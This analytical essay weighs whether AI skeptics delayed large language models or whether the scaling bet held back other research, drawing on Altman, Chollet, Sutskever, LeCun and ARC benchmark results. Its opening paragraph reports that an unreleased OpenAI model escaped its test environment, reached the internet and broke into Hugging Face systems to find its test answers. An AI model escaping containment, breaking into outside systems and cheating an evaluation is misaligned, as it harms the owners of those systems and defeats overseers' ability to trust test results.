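Altman's accusation assumes that faster progress would have been better. He was less sure of that in the July interview, saying that if capabilities kept advancing at this rate, developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI had just discovered that an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to its test. Altman said he had felt this safety incident more strongly than any other.

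A delay in 2018 is a poor substitute for a slowdown in 2026, though the skeptics may have done some good by causing one if more time would be valuable now. Very few people were preparing for powerful language models in 2018, so an extra year would have achieved little. Chips would also have kept improving while nobody used them for large models. When a lab finally tried, it could have moved through several generations of models very quickly, a danger known as an "overhang". A delay would also have postponed safety research that depends on studying capable models.

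The harms of a delay are easier to identify, since people would have waited longer for useful tools and scientific results. Whether those harms outweigh the benefit of extra time depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is and whether anyone would have used the time well. Someone who wants development to slow down today has no strong reason to thank the skeptics of 2018 and little reason to join Altman in blaming them.

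### How long, and for whom

For LLMs, the delay can't have been longer than the three years between the transformer paper of June 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. The dates of Google's hardware and software shorten that limit further. In May 2018, the company announced a TPU system that could perform more than 100,000 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, one such system could have trained GPT-3 in about four months. That November, Shazeer and colleagues published software for splitting a model over many TPUs and used it to train transformers with up to 5 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-2 would have.

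Google could therefore probably have built a model like GPT-3 by mid-2019, about a year before OpenAI, if it had been determined to. A year is a reasonable estimate of the field's delay, and part of that delay was due to how Google allocated its chips. The delay could have been two years if an earlier commitment would also have made the software available sooner. Google lost more time than the field did because it also held back its chatbots, releasing none to the public until 2023.

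Scientific skeptics did little to delay OpenAI before GPT-3, because it had its own money and overruled its internal doubters. Suppliers may have limited its growth after GPT-4, but Altman hasn't said how much capacity they refused to supply or what OpenAI would have done with it. University researchers who dismissed scaling mostly slowed their own work.

Neural network researchers of the 1990s and 2000s, including LeCun, have the best claim to have lost years to doubt. Their doubters thought neural networks didn't work at any size. A fair estimate of the delay is a few years, because the data and cheap hardware also arrived late. Altman's charge is true of some people at some times, but the delay was much shorter than a generation, and the executives who controlled Google's chips contributed more to it than the scientists who publicly criticised scaling.

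## The opposite charge: that the scaling bet held research back

Google failed to build GPT-3 partly because it spread its chips over too many projects. François Chollet, Ilya Sutskever and LeCun think the field has since made the opposite mistake, putting so much into LLMs that it neglected better ideas. They give different reasons, and only Chollet has estimated how long the delay has been.

### Chollet's five to ten years

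Chollet, who created Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks, made the charge in June 2024, while he was working at Google. In *Francois Chollet*, Patel interviewed him and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, on the day they launched a million-dollar AI prize. Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress towards AGI", probably by five to ten years. By his account, OpenAI had caused the leading labs to stop publishing their research and started a wave of hype in which LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called LLMs an off-ramp on the path to AGI. In 2015 or 2016, he said, a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

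People still repeat the claim. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured it on the technology site TechRadar in October.

Chollet must have meant his number as a forecast of how long the field would take to recover, so later results bear on it. It can't refer to time the field had already lost. When he spoke, ChatGPT had been public for about eighteen months and GPT-3 for four years, so even a complete halt in all other research would have set the field back four years at most.

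The prize was for solving ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet had designed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Online workers averaged about 85%. Chollet said that the best LLM-based entry retrained its model on each puzzle during the test, and that without this step such models scored only 1% or 2%.

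Chollet thinks LLMs do badly because they have skill without intelligence. In his view, an LLM stores a huge collection of small solution programs and retrieves the one that fits. Scaling enlarges the collection, which makes the model more useful, but he defines intelligence as the ability to write a new program for an unfamiliar problem. He wanted a hybrid system that reasons by searching through possible programs, with a neural network guiding the search.

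On this account, if the LLM boom delayed anything, it was that hybrid. But Google DeepMind had published an early version six months before the interview. Its system, FunSearch, uses an LLM to propose short programs, runs them, and builds on those that score best. It improved on the best known answers to a problem in pure mathematics. So the boom did not stop researchers from working on Chollet's idea, and they needed an LLM to do it.

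### What Chollet said about reasoning models

In the interview, Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year, and Knoop expected the puzzles to remain unsolved for years. Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of test-time compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet, quoted by Willison, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

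In 2025 Chollet also shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. If the new forecast and his estimate of the delay were both right, AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI. Nothing in the research of the time suggests that anyone was that close.

Chollet still doubts that scale alone is enough. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, he wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the field is moving towards systems that work out solutions to new problems for themselves. He can fairly say that o3 succeeded by doing this, after years of larger pretraining runs had barely raised the score.

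But Chollet had also told Patel that this ability was the "very hard and unobvious part" of building intelligence. Patel's friends who believed in scaling thought developers could add it to an LLM fairly easily. OpenAI, the company Chollet accused of causing the delay, then added it to one. If the next big advance on Chollet's own test started from an LLM, it is hard to see LLMs as an off-ramp.

### Sutskever's age of research

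Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's scaling work, then left to start the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought the age of research was now returning, "just with big computers". He said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone had started to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas.

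His explanation is mostly about risk. A company that buys more data and computing power for pretraining knows it will get a better model, whereas one that pays people to look for a new method may get nothing. A whole industry can therefore settle on one approach even if everyone in it is thinking clearly. This is more convincing than LeCun's remark that the other side is hypnotised, and it doesn't rely on Altman's idea that people cling to an identity.

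Sutskever's charge is also milder than Chollet's. He doesn't call the age of scaling a mistake or estimate how much time was lost to it. He expects a hundred times more scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything. He thinks current models lack generalisation, and compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100.

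Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 give some support to his view that ideas now matter more. This test, launched in March 2026, puts an AI agent into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and stores its notes. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Changing the harness added about 37 points, while changing the model added fewer than 8. However, a harness can only draw out abilities the model already has, so the comparison doesn't show that a better harness could replace scale.

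Both critics have a stake in the argument. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, and Sutskever argues to investors that a company can win with a better idea and fewer chips. Chollet has left Google and started a lab with Knoop to work on program search.

### LeCun's advice to students

In May 2024, while still at Meta, LeCun told students at VivaTech not to work on LLMs if they wanted to build the next generation of AI. He said LLMs were in the hands of large companies and "there's nothing you can bring to the table", Analytics India Magazine reported. He gave researchers the same advice in Paris in February 2025, according to Language Log. By April 2026 he had put it on a slide in red capitals: "IF YOU ARE INTERESTED IN HUMAN-LEVEL AI, DON'T WORK ON LLMs." The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) adds that he urged fellow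 scientists to "abandon" generative models.

The advice rests on a practical reason and a scientific one. The practical reason is that a student can't compete with Google at training giant models, which would be a sound reason even if LLMs led straight to AGI. The scientific reason is sound only if LLMs are a dead end.

The practical reason is weaker than it was in 2024, because outsiders can now do a lot with models that companies give away. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a free Chinese LLM. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles than the original, using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder credits many small improvements in design and training rather than a single breakthrough. The 48 processor-hours don't include the computing used to train the original model,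 which a company had already paid for.

With his slide, LeCun, an eminent scientist, also tried to steer people away from a line of research, which is close to what Altman accuses skeptics of doing. The slide has probably done little harm to LLM research, which has plenty of people, and a student who follows the advice makes the field slightly more varied.

### Money and talent

According to NYU's summary of LeCun's January interview, the emphasis on LLMs "risks stalling" the development of genuinely intelligent systems. Researchers have measured signs of this concentration. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies built nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, though universities still produced the most highly cited research. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2024), by Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, examined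 about 17,000 papers on LLMs and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from areas of computer science outside language processing.

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, and that work involving companies was less varied than academic work. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later, so the release can't have caused that narrowing.

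The number of researchers working on other topics can grow even as their share of the field shrinks. NeurIPS received about 1,800 papers in 2015 and more than 21,000 in 2025, roughly twelve times as many. Unless more than nine-tenths of the 2025 papers were about LLMs, there were more papers on other topics than the whole conference received in 2015. If the field grew a thousandfold, as Chollet says, 99% of researchers could work on LLMs and the remaining 1% would still be ten times as many as the entire field had in 2015. To show that LLMs crowded out other work, he would need evidence that they attracted the most talented people or the money for expensive experiments.

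LeCun's experience at Meta is an example. According to French Tech Journal, his world-model project had the support of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Andrew Bosworth, its technology chief. In 2025 Zuckerberg created a group to connect Meta's research lab with the developers of its LLM, Llama, and the lab was drawn into short-term work. Meta took researchers' time away from a long-term project for the sake of LLMs, but the loss to the field was small. LeCun left, and by March 2026 AMI Labs had raised more than a hundred times what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2017. His former colleagues at Meta went on to build a much larger JEPA.

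The strongest case for a longer delay comes from LLM research itself. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that an LLM solves more problems if it writes out its reasoning step by step. Knoop found this so striking that he quit an executive job to work on AI. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In between, the leading labs put a great deal of effort into bigger pretraining runs, and Sutskever says o1's reasoning was "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". A lab less occupied with pretraining might have built a reasoning model sooner.

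Reasoning models probably weren't feasible much before GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some of its attempts right, and earlier models rarely solved hard problems. If so, the bet on pretraining delayed reasoning models by eighteen months at most, and it also produced the base models they needed.

### Secrecy

Knoop cited the reports on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as examples of secrecy. OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the model's size, its training data, its training method and the computing power used. Knoop pointed out that open publication gave the field the transformer, and therefore LLMs. Keeping results private is a bet that one lab will make the next breakthrough without outside help.

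The leading companies do disclose less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. It fell partly because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

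Secrets of this kind don't seem to last long. OpenAI explained very little about how it trained o1, but four months after its release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, with a description of the training method. If other ideas spread at a similar speed, secrecy delays the field by months for each one. Those delays can add up when one discovery depends on another, though it would take a long chain of discoveries to reach Chollet's five to ten years.

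Competitors have no reason to recreate failed experiments, however. Chollet said the big labs had tried ARC, got bad results and published nothing. Other researchers may then waste time repeating failures they don't know about. Nobody outside the labs can measure this harm, so it could be larger than the visible harm.

Chollet's claim that OpenAI "single-handedly changed the game" is also doubtful. Google published the transformer when it had no chatbot to protect. Once LLMs began to earn money, every company had a reason to keep its methods private, whichever had been first. LeCun says talk of restricting publications was one of his reasons for leaving Meta. Sutskever is now secretive too. When Patel asked him how to make models learn as well as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

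Openness has survived in some places. Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2, LeCun argued strongly for it, and an industry of start-ups followed its release. Chinese labs now release the best open models. As their own remedy, Chollet and Knoop require ARC Prize winners to publish their solutions. The contest received 90 papers in 2024 and 708 in 2026, according to Faisal's report.

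### Computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in large AI systems rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Universities and governments had most of the rest. The data cover only a fraction of the world's systems, but a shift that large is unlikely to come from gaps in the sample.

Sutskever thinks this matters less for new ideas than people assume. Like AlexNet, the transformer needed little hardware. No experiment in the paper that introduced it used more than 64 graphics processors, which he estimates equal about two of today's. In a more recent example, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%, though on a different set of puzzles.

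*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that explains a puzzle, without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and each puzzle took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which supports Chollet's preference for hybrids.

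Patel raised a good objection to Sutskever's argument. The transformer didn't become famous at once. People adopted it because it kept working as they gave it more computing power, and a lab with fifty promising ideas can't tell which is the next transformer without similar tests. Sutskever agreed about the history but thought SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. University departments usually don't, so unequal access to computing power keeps people from testing ideas more than it keeps them from having ideas.

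Without the demand for LLMs, however, manufacturers would have made far fewer of these chips, so companies did not take most of them away from universities. The demand raised prices, which hurts small laboratories, but the companies' spending also paid for better chips and for the open models that people like Frieder use.

### What the boom paid for

LeCun complained at Brown that investors had put "literally hundreds of billions" into an industry that counts on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence. AMI Labs' $1.03 billion is less than 1% of that, but it is still an enormous sum for an approach with no product, as is SSI's $3 billion. It's hard to imagine investors offering either amount before ChatGPT made them eager to own part of the next big thing in AI.

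If JEPA turns out to be the way to human-level AI, LeCun will have a better case that the field lost time. He set out the plan in 2022 and raised the money for his company almost four years later. But Meta paid for his research in the meantime, which produced V-JEPA 2. The delay would be the time his team could have saved with a larger budget at Meta, which is probably much less than four years.

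LLMs also help people who work on alternatives to them. Case and Danger, for example, used Claude for code and research. In mathematics, LLMs have settled questions that people had worked on for decades. Any estimate of the time lost to the bet on scaling has to subtract the time these tools have saved, which is growing.

### When both charges can be true

Altman's charge is most plausible for the years before GPT-3, when Google had enough chips to train a giant language model but didn't commit them to one. The opposite charge fits the years after ChatGPT, when nearly every company made the same bet on scaling. Sutskever's account of the field's history is consistent with both. He told Patel that people in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to convince anyone of them, while today the computers are big enough and ideas are scarce.

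The language researchers surveyed in 2022 could likewise have underestimated what scaling would achieve and still been right that other work was getting too little attention.

The strongest versions of the two charges conflict. If LLMs lead away from AGI, as Chollet said in 2024, then anyone who slowed them down before 2020 helped the search for AGI. If LLMs are the main route to AGI, then the money and talent that moved to them after 2022 mostly went to the right place, and critics of the scaling bet have to show which neglected idea would have reached AGI sooner.
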